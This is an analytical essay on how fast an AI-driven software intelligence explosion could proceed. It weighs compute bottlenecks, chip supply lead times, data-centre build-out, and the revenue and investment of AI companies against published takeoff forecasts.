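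Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that frontier researchers, whose work needs more compute, would keep only 40% of their speed. From this they estimated that a researcher who works 30 times faster on the same hardware, and so has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, would be 22% as productive per hour of work. That gives a sevenfold overall gain, which they used in one of their estimates of the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier.

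Fitting the production function above to the Slack answers gives a σ of about 0.64 and a weight of 0.12 on compute. Labour and compute are clearly complements at that σ, but the ceiling on research effort is about 40 times the starting level because the weight on compute is low. I wouldn't rely on answers from six people whose work needs relatively little compute, but the fit shows that σ alone doesn't determine how much research can speed up without more chips.

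Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shaky data and that experiments are the best way to improve it. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI labour to keep costs down. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone helped little but doubling both helped a lot, researchers and compute would be complements.

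How companies use their chips also provides some evidence. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. It presumably expected those coders to be more useful than anything else it could have done with the chips, including experiments. But OpenAI didn't report the share itself, and the first AI coders may be far more useful than additional ones.

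### Software progress that needs larger computers

Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains when developers use a lot of compute but fairly small ones when they don't. Cunningham and colleagues cite research by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that algorithmic progress in the main stage of training has been about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x a year at small scale.

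Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with this formula, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the company gets more compute. They also suggest a more hopeful interpretation, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for improvements that work at the scale they have.

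This matters for estimates of r, the returns to software research, which come from years when compute was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and their 90% intervals together run from 0.4 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that fully automated research would reach ten times its starting pace in about a year and a half if r equals the average of those central estimates. They leave out limits on compute and data, and they acknowledge that past growth in compute probably makes r look higher than it would be with a fixed stock of chips.

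### Getting more from each experiment

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that coding about 100 times faster would make research five times faster, even allowing for time spent waiting on experiments. Faster coding alone would produce that speedup only if researchers now spent about 80% of their time on code, so the estimate depends largely on using chips better.

Suppose a company gives its most promising project 20% of its compute. Today, giving the project all the compute would make it only about 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often be idle while the team wrote the next experiment. If AI could write the code almost instantly, the same increase could make the project about 5 times faster. AI coders could also watch experiments as they run and stop them once the result is clear. At present, even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching.

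I find this the most convincing reply to the bottleneck argument, because AI wouldn't need better ideas than people have. A fivefold speedup is also possible when labour and compute are fairly strong complements, since it requires a σ of at least about 0.7 in the production function with equal weights. But the individual gains are guesses, and once a company is using all its chips and catching nearly all its bugs, more coders have little left to improve.

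AI with better research taste could speed up research further by choosing more informative experiments. Whitfill and Wu's formula leaves this out because it treats all labour as equally skilled. Learning three times as much from each experiment would have the same effect as having three times the chips. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than top humans, though this estimate is also extrapolated from differences between people. Their takeoff begins with a superhuman coder, which need not have good research taste, so this gain may not be available at the start.

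Researchers can also run smaller experiments and predict what would happen at full scale. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier. If an experiment a thousandth of the size is as informative, a company can run 1,000 times as many on the same chips. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments and might learn to make better ones. But small tests can miss improvements that appear only at large scale. For example, a company that had tried the transformer only on a small computer might have underestimated it.

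A one-time improvement in choosing or shrinking experiments gives a one-time speedup. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI continues to find such improvements. If labour and experiments are perfect complements and r would otherwise be about 1.4, near the average of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each doubling of software efficiency has to increase the number of useful experiments by about 65%. That seems possible for a while, but nobody has measured it.

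Better algorithms might let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* points out that algorithmic improvements have made both experiments and training runs more efficient. If researchers run tests at a fixed level of capability, doubling efficiency lets them run twice as many. But if they need to test ideas on models as capable as the latest one, they will use the saved compute to make the experiments more advanced. Whitfill and Wu assume the second case, in which better algorithms don't increase the number of frontier experiments.

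Companies could also shift to research that needs less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention theory, studying how models work internally, and building elaborate software around existing models. This would help at first, but neglected parts of the system could then limit overall progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the compute. Making one of them infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. They expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which AI rapidly improves the parts it can work on and then progress slows.

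### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulate a takeoff in which compute never grows. It begins when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times faster, so research labour rises 900-fold. They assume a σ of 1, halfway between the optimistic and pessimistic cases, and acknowledge that this is an important assumption. With their median values, the equations are:

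research effort = L^0.5 × C^0.5

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−0.25) × (research effort)^0.6

Since L grows in step with S and C is fixed, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(0.3 − 0.25) = S^0.05. Each doubling of software therefore takes about 97% as long as the one before. The value of r is 0.3 ÷ 0.25 = 1.2, which already allows for labour having only half the weight in research. The acceleration is slight, and it doesn't last, because Davidson and Houlden make r fall towards zero as software approaches its ultimate limits.

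They reached an r of 1.2 by starting with an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it.

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
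| Returns get worse as software improves | 1.2 |

The two adjustments for fixed compute together cut r by more than half, from 4 to 1.7. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for experiments, although their formula would halve it if experiment compute had been growing as fast as research labour. They chose the smaller cut because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that the number of such experiments has not been rising. On that view, past software progress happened without a growing supply of important experiments.

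They also estimated how much the first fully automated researchers would speed up software progress. Their equations give a speedup of 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers, once converted to software progress, give 10 to 28 times. They chose a more cautious range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| Progress, measured at the recent pace | Chance of it happening within one year | Chance of it happening within four months |
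|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

A year of progress here means what chips and software together have recently achieved in a year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that to software, so with compute fixed, AI has to produce six years' worth of software progress to make three years of total progress. They estimate, very roughly, a 20% chance that the software intelligence explosion would be faster than AI 2027's median forecast. Allowing for the time needed to train new models hardly changes their results.

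The chance of making three years of progress in one year depends mainly on the initial speedup. If software research becomes six times faster and stays at that speed, it produces six years of software progress in a year, which is enough to reach that result without any acceleration. About 60% of the initial speedups in Davidson and Houlden's range are above six, close to their 60% chance of three years' progress in one. Acceleration matters more for making the same progress in four months. Research at a constant speed would have to be 18 times faster than before, and only about a fifth of their range is above 18, yet progress is that fast in about 40% of the simulations.

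Their results are sensitive to σ. If it were 0.83 instead of 1, with equal weights at the start, a 1% increase in labour would raise research effort by 0.5% at first, but by only 0.2% after labour had grown 900-fold. With their other median values, r would drop from 1.2 to about 0.5, so progress would slow from the beginning. Even if the initial speedup were still 8, I calculate that the first year would bring somewhat less than two years of progress, compared with about three in their median case.

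A σ of 0.5 would rule out a fast takeoff on fixed compute unless AI got much more out of each experiment. Research effort could at most double. If software provides half of AI progress, doubling the pace of software progress would only make up for the chips the company was no longer adding.

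## How soon could extra chips arrive once takeoff begins?

If a shortage of experiments holds back automated researchers, a company will want more compute immediately during a takeoff. Some will arrive whatever its AI does, because factories will still be delivering chips that customers ordered a year or two earlier. Models represent these deliveries as an exogenous compute path. The investment and hardware loops depend on additional chips, which arrive only if better AI leads somebody to place new orders, build a new factory or repurpose existing chips.

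### Chips that are already running

A company's quickest option is to reassign chips from customers to its own researchers, which requires no delivery or installation. In AI 2027, OpenBrain shifts compute towards experiments over nine months, but no physical obstacle prevents a faster change.

A company can do this only once, though, and its gain depends on how much compute its customers were using. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. Turning every customer away would therefore have doubled its compute for research and training. OpenBrain uses only 20% of its compute for customers in early 2027, so the same step would increase its compute for everything else by only a quarter.

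Renting chips from another company can be almost as quick. Anthropic ran short of compute in early 2026 because it had planned for tenfold yearly growth. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports its chief executive as saying that revenue and usage grew at an 80-fold yearly rate in the first quarter. On 6 May, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis. Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity* quotes Anthropic as saying it would get more than 220,000 chips "within the month". Epoch AI rates the site at 276,000 H100-equivalents and assumes that Anthropic was using it by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement. That is 23% of the compute Epoch AI estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

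Four weeks is a best case because it excludes the negotiations. The chips were also not ideal for research. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used to train Grok* reports that the site's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training SpaceX's own model. Anthropic said it would use the site for its paying subscribers. Chips like these can still help research indirectly if using them to serve customers frees up chips that are better for training.

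How much more compute a company can rent depends on how many others are trying to expand at the same time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so in principle it could have expanded several times over without any new chips. But the five largest developers together already used between a third and a half. If they all tried to expand at once, their combined compute could grow only two- or threefold, and only if everyone else who runs AI gave up their chips, including the cloud companies' other customers and the social media companies that use them for recommendation systems. Rental prices had already risen about 30% by May 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to Anthropic's and OpenAI's search for more capacity.

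### From the factory to the data centre

Manufacturers have also sold millions of chips that are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips start running one quarter after sale, or about 12 million if the delay is two quarters. Switching on the rest immediately would have raised the world's running compute by 25% to 67%.

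That delay has already shortened. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installing new hardware took about three months, and by late 2025 it said this happened "within weeks". Faster installation can't remove the whole delay, because Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server manufacturer, before the data centre's owner receives them.

A new order takes longer. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to use enough of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, to draw about 3.5 gigawatts of power. City AM's *Broadcom tightens grip on AI infrastructure with Anthropic, Google deal* reports that this capacity becomes available from 2027, at least eight months after the agreement. Anthropic was among the biggest buyers in the world, its revenue was growing very fast, and it was short of compute when it signed. A company that placed a similar order at the start of a one-year takeoff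 would therefore receive its first chips near the end of that year.

### How fast world supply is growing

New orders take this long because other customers have already reserved most of what the chip industry can make. Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, written in April 2025, has the world's stock of AI chips growing 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The growth rate is the product of two others:

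2.25 ≈ 1.35 (more computation from each unit of chip area) × 1.65 (more chip area produced)

Dean bases the figure of 1.65 on the three main components of an AI chip. Logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into processors, come mostly from TSMC. High-bandwidth memory, stacked chips that supply the processor with data, comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to the memory. Dean expects raw capacity for memory and packaging to double every year. He then divides by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make, which gives a growth factor of about 1.65 a year.

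Wafers were plentiful by comparison. Dean estimates that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced production in 2023, so the industry could double its use every year and still need no more than about 40% by 2027. After that, he expects limits on wafer production to slow growth in chip output from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

We can check the early part of this forecast against later estimates. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In January 2026 it estimated that all AI chips together needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) covers the shortages further up the supply chain.

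| | AI 2027's forecast | Epoch AI's later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12 to 16 million running |
| Growth of the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | About threefold |
| Yearly growth in new compute | 2.2- to 2.4-fold | About 2.5-fold |
| Power for AI at the end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | More than 10 gigawatts |
| What limits output | Packaging and memory, then wafers after 2027 | Packaging until early 2025, then memory through 2027, with wafers getting scarcer |

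Chip supply has grown about as fast as Dean forecast, or slightly faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Dean's estimate for the whole world's production in 2023 was also 2 million. Broadcom's AI chip revenue more than tripled in the past year, and its chief executive said its AI business might double in 2027, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*.

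These figures measure how supply grows when buyers already want every chip they can get, so they don't directly show how much faster it could grow in a takeoff. The nearest precedent is 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for chips. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity grew at about sixfold a year during that surge. This is the best evidence against treating compute as fixed in a one-year takeoff, because it shows that chip output can respond to demand for AI within a year.

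It would be hard to repeat because in 2023 AI chips used only a small part of the industry's capacity. By late 2025 the four largest American chip designers were taking 80% to 85% of the world's advanced packaging and nearly all its high-bandwidth memory, according to Epoch AI. They still used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, so they could get more of those by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They can't get much more high-bandwidth memory this way because other buyers take so little of it.

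### When money can't hurry the factories

During the memory shortage, customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for the machines in them. Epoch AI still expected in May 2026 that memory would stay scarce through 2027, at least another 19 months. The shortage of packaging, which was the main bottleneck in late 2024, eased during 2025 as TSMC expanded. Expanding packaging lines can therefore make a difference within about a year if the work starts early enough, but new memory lines appear to take longer.

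Chip factories take even longer to build. Epoch AI's GATE assumes 1.6 to 2.2 years, and Davidson used a range of two to five years. Making, packaging and installing the chips then takes more time. A factory ordered at the start of a three-year takeoff might contribute during the last year. In a one-year takeoff, the only new factories that could contribute are those already under construction when it begins.

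Even without any response to AI, the world's stock of chips would grow considerably in a year. If the takeoff begins at the end of 2027 and Dean's slower growth starts immediately, production would grow about 1.69-fold a year (1.35 × 1.25). Dean expects the industry to make 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027, so it would make about 101 million in 2028, and the stock would double from 100 million to 201 million. After three years the stock would be 6.6 times its initial size, compared with 11 times if it had kept growing 2.25-fold a year. These figures ignore chips that wear out. The wafer shortage hardly affects the first year, but because of it, extra factories could make much more difference in a longer takeoff.

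Chips also need electricity. Dean expects AI data centres to use 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027, about four times as much as in 2025. He expects the power needed per H100-equivalent to fall from 1,000 watts in 2024 to 550 in 2027 as chips become more efficient. A data centre that replaced its 2024 chips with 2027 ones could run almost twice as much computation on the same power supply.

Companies have added power quickly when they planned for it. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* shows Colossus 1 doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents in less than six months after September 2024. The record for the largest data centre has doubled about every seven months since then.

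Larger projects take years. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom and two finance companies plan more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, more than two years after the article was published. These dates include the wait for chips, buildings and power. They suggest that a company could expand a prepared site during a one-year takeoff, but could add tens of gigawatts only if it had started beforehand.

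### Better chips from the same factories

The chip technology loop avoids much of this construction, because existing factories can make the better chips. But Dean expects AI to improve hardware very little. In AI 2027, AI-aided design improves one year's chips from 2.2 to 2.4 times an H100, a gain of 9%. Without it, the industry would make 55 million H100-equivalents in 2027 instead of 60 million, so AI's contribution increases the year-end stock by about 5%.

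Dean's two reasons are that each further improvement in chips is harder to find, and that he expects companies to assign most of their automated researchers to other work. The second reason is weaker if software research is short of chips to run experiments on, because a company with a million automated researchers waiting for chips would lose little by having half of them design better ones.

Even a much better chip design would take time to raise the world's total computing power. Suppose the world has 100 million H100-equivalents running when takeoff begins and adds another 100 million a year. Three months later, AI produces a design that is twice as good. Every factory switches to it immediately, and the new chips take three months to install. A year after takeoff begins, 250 million H100-equivalents are running instead of 200 million, a gain of 25%. This is a very favourable case, since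 chips normally take 2.3 years to become twice as efficient at Dean's rate of improvement, a factor of 1.35 a year.

Forethought estimates that factories need about 12 months to make as many chips as already exist. A developer could get enough for one large training run sooner by reserving all the new chips for itself. Part of the gain would then come from its larger share of the world's chips rather than from the chips' design.

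Events in 2025 and 2026 support this division between slow design and fast production. In his forecast, Dean took OpenAI's plan to design its own chip as an early sign that AI companies would move into hardware. Broadcom had started shipping that chip by September 2026, according to CRN, well over a year after the forecast. Once a better design is ready, it can add computing power much faster. Broadcom shipped 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI. The average chip therefore became about 20% more powerful in three months.

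Neither case shows that AI designed the chips. OpenAI's chip confirms that AI companies want their own hardware, but they could also get it by hiring human engineers. The TPU figures measure only the finished product. So Dean's 9% is still a guess about how much AI will help, with little public evidence for or against it.

H100-equivalents may also miss some of the improvement. They measure raw processing, but how fast chips can run AI agents depends heavily on memory and the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes memory and connections, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Dean expected AI-aided design to help mainly through specialised chips for running AI. Such chips would give a company more automated researchers but would do less for experiments that need a lot of raw processing.

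Forethought estimates that chips could improve about 100-fold within the current technology, and about a million-fold before they reach a physical limit on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing. If chips improved 1.35-fold a year, the first 100-fold would take about 15 years, so physical limits wouldn't constrain the loop in a short takeoff.

### Factories that build factories

Better designs eventually need more factories too, and the chip production loop could supply them. The loop would probably begin with AI instructing people who do the physical work. *The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI might transform physical production, estimates that this could raise output about tenfold. More productive workers would contribute a factor of 2, better-run organisations a factor of 3, and additional manual workers another factor of 2.

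The estimate seems plausible for an economy with time to adjust. It is higher than Davidson's guess that automating every cognitive task would raise world output sixfold if nobody added equipment. Chip factories have less room for such quick gains because their output depends mainly on expensive machines. Dean cites reports that TSMC's advanced production lines were sometimes running at only 70% of capacity. Running them at full capacity would have raised output by about 40%, but they have since become busier.

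Robots would remove the need for human workers, but they have to be built first. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, robot output currently doubles about every three years, averaged across types of robot, and it can't rise much faster until new robot factories open. Most parts are not in short supply. The main exception is high-precision reducers, the gears that control a robot's joints. Their supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, 30 times the current output of about 17,000. Epoch AI expects this limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand.

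At the average growth rate, humanoid robot output would take about 15 years to reach today's limit. A takeoff would presumably increase demand for robots greatly, but human workers and the few robots available would still have to build more factories first. Robots are therefore a poor source of extra chips in a one-year takeoff, and probably in a three-year one.

Growth could be much faster once machines can do all the work. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses standard data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. AI chip output has recently grown nearly as fast, at 1.65-fold a year on Dean's figures, but the chip industry did this by taking capacity from other products and expanding a few specialised production lines. An automated economy could sustain that pace after those options ran out.

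If chip output grew 1.25-fold a year, as Dean expects after 2027, it would rise ninefold in ten years, compared with about 1,000-fold if it doubled every year. Neither figure counts improvements in the chips themselves. Binder's estimate applies to an economy that is already fully automated, so it leaves out the years needed to reach that point.

The production loop could also expand chip output far beyond any existing plan. Forethought estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billion-fold if people could use all the sun's energy. The 100,000-fold increase would take 17 years if production doubled every year.

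Forethought thinks the pace might eventually exceed even that. It notes that fruit flies, and so their brains, can double in number within days, which shows that nature can build computing devices very quickly. A chip factory must make something more general-purpose than a fly's brain, and Forethought treats the comparison only as evidence of what might be possible. We can't infer from it how long the first automated factories would take to build.

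### What can arrive in time

The table compares each source's lead time with takeoffs of different lengths. The ratings are rough judgements of how much compute each source could add beyond what was already on order.

| Source of extra compute | Lead time | Three months | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a company's own chips to research | Almost none (nine months in AI 2027) | Large | Large | Used up early | Used up early |
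| Renting chips from other users | About a month once both sides agree | Some | Large | Used up early | Used up early |
| Installing sold chips sooner | Weeks to six months | Some | Some | Small | Small |
| New orders from existing production lines | At least eight months | None | Small | Large | Large |
| More packaging | About a year | None | Small | Large | Large |
| More memory | Probably over 19 months | None | None | Large | Large |
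| Better chip designs | Over a year for OpenAI's first chip, then up to a year to match the existing stock | None | Small | Large | Large |
| More data centres and power | Under six months to double one site, over two years for 20 gigawatts | None | Small | Large | Large |
| New chip factories | 1.6 to 5 years | None | None | Some | Large |
| Factories built by robots | Years to build the robots, after which output might double yearly | None | None | Small | Large |

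In a one-year takeoff, nearly all the extra compute has to come from chips that already exist. Suppose a company has 12% of the world's AI compute and uses half of it for research and training. During the year, it raises the fraction used for research and training to 80% and its share of the world's compute to 20%, a larger increase in share than OpenAI achieved in 2025. Together, these changes multiply its research compute by 2.7. If the world's supply also grows 2.25-fold, the company ends the year with six times as much research compute. Most of the 2.7-fold increase comes from taking chips from customers and competitors, so the whole industry could not do the same.

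A three-year takeoff allows time for new orders, better designs and more memory, and the earliest new factories might help towards the end. Over ten years, factories and power plants would matter more than any reallocation, and robots could raise the increase in chip output from ninefold to 1,000-fold.

These lead times all come from an industry that humans run, and a takeoff might shorten them. Forethought describes a scenario in which software improves so much within months that the resulting AI finds faster ways to build factories and integrate new technology, so the hardware loops start without the usual years of delay. But in that scenario, most of the software progress happens first, on existing chips. Faster construction could help AI improve further, but it would come too late to contribute to that earlier progress.

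## Does a fast takeoff have to pay for itself?

Someone has to pay for most of the computing power used in a short takeoff before the takeoff begins, because new chips take so long to arrive. One view is that this money must come from AI sales, so AI has to earn a great deal before a takeoff is possible. A stronger view is that sales must also keep rising during the takeoff, or progress will stall. Others expect investors to pay for the chips in expectation of future profits, long before sales cover the cost.

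The models of takeoff make different assumptions about this.

| Model | Does AI's revenue fund the build-up? | Must revenue keep rising during takeoff? | Do investors pay before revenue arrives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | Yes, from 2026 | No | Yes, until 2026 |
| AI Futures Model | Not modelled | No | Not modelled |
| Full Takeoff Model | No | No, though higher world output adds to spending | Yes, once AI could automate 6% of tasks |
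| GATE | No | No, though the planner must expect higher output | Yes, from the start |

Developers can't run out of money in any of these models, so the models can't show what would happen if investors lost confidence or customers stopped buying. Company accounts give a better idea of how close the developers are to running out of money.

### What AI companies earn

OpenAI and Anthropic appear to earn most of what customers pay for frontier AI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) at over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025 and had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Their combined run rate grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August.

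Anthropic's revenue figure rested on press reports until October, when the company published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) gives $33.2 billion for the first nine months, from an updated filing. That leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, an annual rate of about $68 billion, so the earlier reports were about right.

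Anthropic's revenue growth has slowed, though, from about 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters to 1.5-fold between the second and third. If the slower pace lasted a year, revenue would still grow 4.5-fold.

OpenAI's current revenue is less certain. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report, based on one unnamed source, that OpenAI told investors in October its run rate had reached $50 billion and would be $70 billion by the end of the year. Axios had reported in September, also from unnamed sources, that the figure was already near $70 billion. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures also aren't directly comparable, because when customers buy AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

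Revenue matters for takeoff mainly through what is left after paying for chips. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned about 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, with revenue of $11.6 billion against compute costs of $5.6 billion, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports. It also made its first quarterly operating profit, close to $1 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). (Its headline loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year came mostly from an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares, which cost it no cash.)

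OpenAI's sales covered less than 40% of its costs in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, cites leaked accounts, verified by the Financial Times, that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. Almost half of the spending went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. OpenAI could keep growing only because investors paid for most of its costs.

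### AI 2027's revenue forecast

In April 2025, AI 2027 forecast that the leading AI company would have revenue of $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, with a run rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. One critic called this path implausible, since OpenAI didn't expect revenue of $125 billion until 2029. He argued that investors care about profit in the end, so a company that kept losing money could not keep raising exponentially larger sums. He projected that a single company's research budget for 2028 would exceed the $155 billion that venture capitalists invested in all enterprise software companies in 2024. A member of the AI 2027 team replied that the forecast depended on the scenario's rapid progress in AI and was never meant as a median.

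So far revenue has been higher than forecast. OpenAI's $13 billion in 2025 was slightly below the predicted $14 billion, but Anthropic passed a run rate of $50 billion several months early. If Anthropic's fourth quarter only matches its third, its 2026 revenue will be about $50 billion, compared with the forecast $45 billion.

The accounting difference could reduce that lead. According to Nolan, almost half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If those companies kept more than about half of the price, Anthropic's run rate would fall below $50 billion on OpenAI's stricter method of counting. OpenAI had reached $50 billion on that method by October, if the report of what it told investors is right, so the forecast holds on either method.

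When the critic called the scenario's revenue implausible, he said he was assuming its pace of AI progress. Actual progress has been roughly 65% to 75% as fast, yet revenue has kept to the scenario's schedule. Businesses have evidently been willing to pay more for a given level of AI than he expected. This revenue has also required less compute than AI 2027 forecast. It projected that the leading company would spend $40 billion on compute in 2026, whereas Anthropic was spending at a rate of about $22 billion a year in the second quarter.

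He also underestimated how much money investors would provide. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the company will receive about $79.4 billion from the November share sale. Together, that is $144 billion for one company in one year, nearly as much as his total for enterprise software. But Anthropic was just becoming profitable when it raised this money, which fits his argument that investors want to see profit. OpenAI's losses in 2025 are better evidence that investors will also fund a company before it makes a profit.

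It is too early to judge the forecast for 2027. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year from its third-quarter level to average $140 billion that year. That is roughly half its latest growth rate, but still extremely fast for a company of that size.

### Who pays for the data centres

AI developers rent most of their chips, so much of the investment appears in other companies' accounts. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

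| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Share of US economic output |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5% of output. The totals in the table include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some spending outside the United States. The 2026 figures come mostly from the companies' guidance, while the 2027 figures are Wachter and Wachter's estimates from contracts and statements about future demand.

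This spending is far larger than AI's current revenue. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI industry had a run rate of about $175 billion in June 2026, less than a quarter of the five companies' planned spending for the year. The comparison shows that companies are building for customers they don't yet have, but not that the spending is unprofitable, because data centres earn money over several years.

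Even very profitable companies have started seeking outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) mentions Google's plan to raise $80 billion for AI. Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers. If Google and Meta raised the full amounts, the money would cover just over half of their combined 2026 capital spending. The rest would have to come from their existing businesses or debt, and borrowing has become more expensive.

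Suppliers also finance some of their customers. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $114.5 billion with Google over the next seven to ten years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. These investments could pay for roughly a third of what Anthropic has promised to buy from the two companies. This gets data centres built sooner, but if Anthropic's sales disappointed, Amazon and Google would lose both a customer and part of their investment, just when they were deciding how many more chips to buy.

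Investors' confidence can change quickly. The Paypers reports that in early October prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, but after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November they discussed valuations of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion. Two weeks later, Anthropic still sold its shares above its proposed price range.

### What the spending reveals about investors' expectations

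Wachter and Wachter calculate how much productivity would have to rise to justify this spending. They assume that companies buy equipment until the last dollar spent on it earns just enough to cover its yearly cost. For AI equipment, they put that cost at 40 cents per dollar, with 15 cents for investors' returns and 25 cents for wear and obsolescence. If AI makes all the equipment more productive, the last dollar earns more than its cost, so companies buy more until the return falls back to 40 cents. In their model, companies want twice as much equipment when productivity doubles.

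They use 2022 as the year before the boom. If that year's $155 billion just replaced the quarter of the equipment that wore out, the companies had $620 billion of it. They then assume that productivity jumped, and that the companies bought all the extra equipment they wanted in 2024 and only replaced what wore out in the next three years. Total spending over the four years would be:

(new stock − 620) + 0.25 × 620 + 3 × 0.25 × new stock = 2,452

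The figure on the right is actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars. The new stock is about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times the old one. On this reasoning, companies must believe that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

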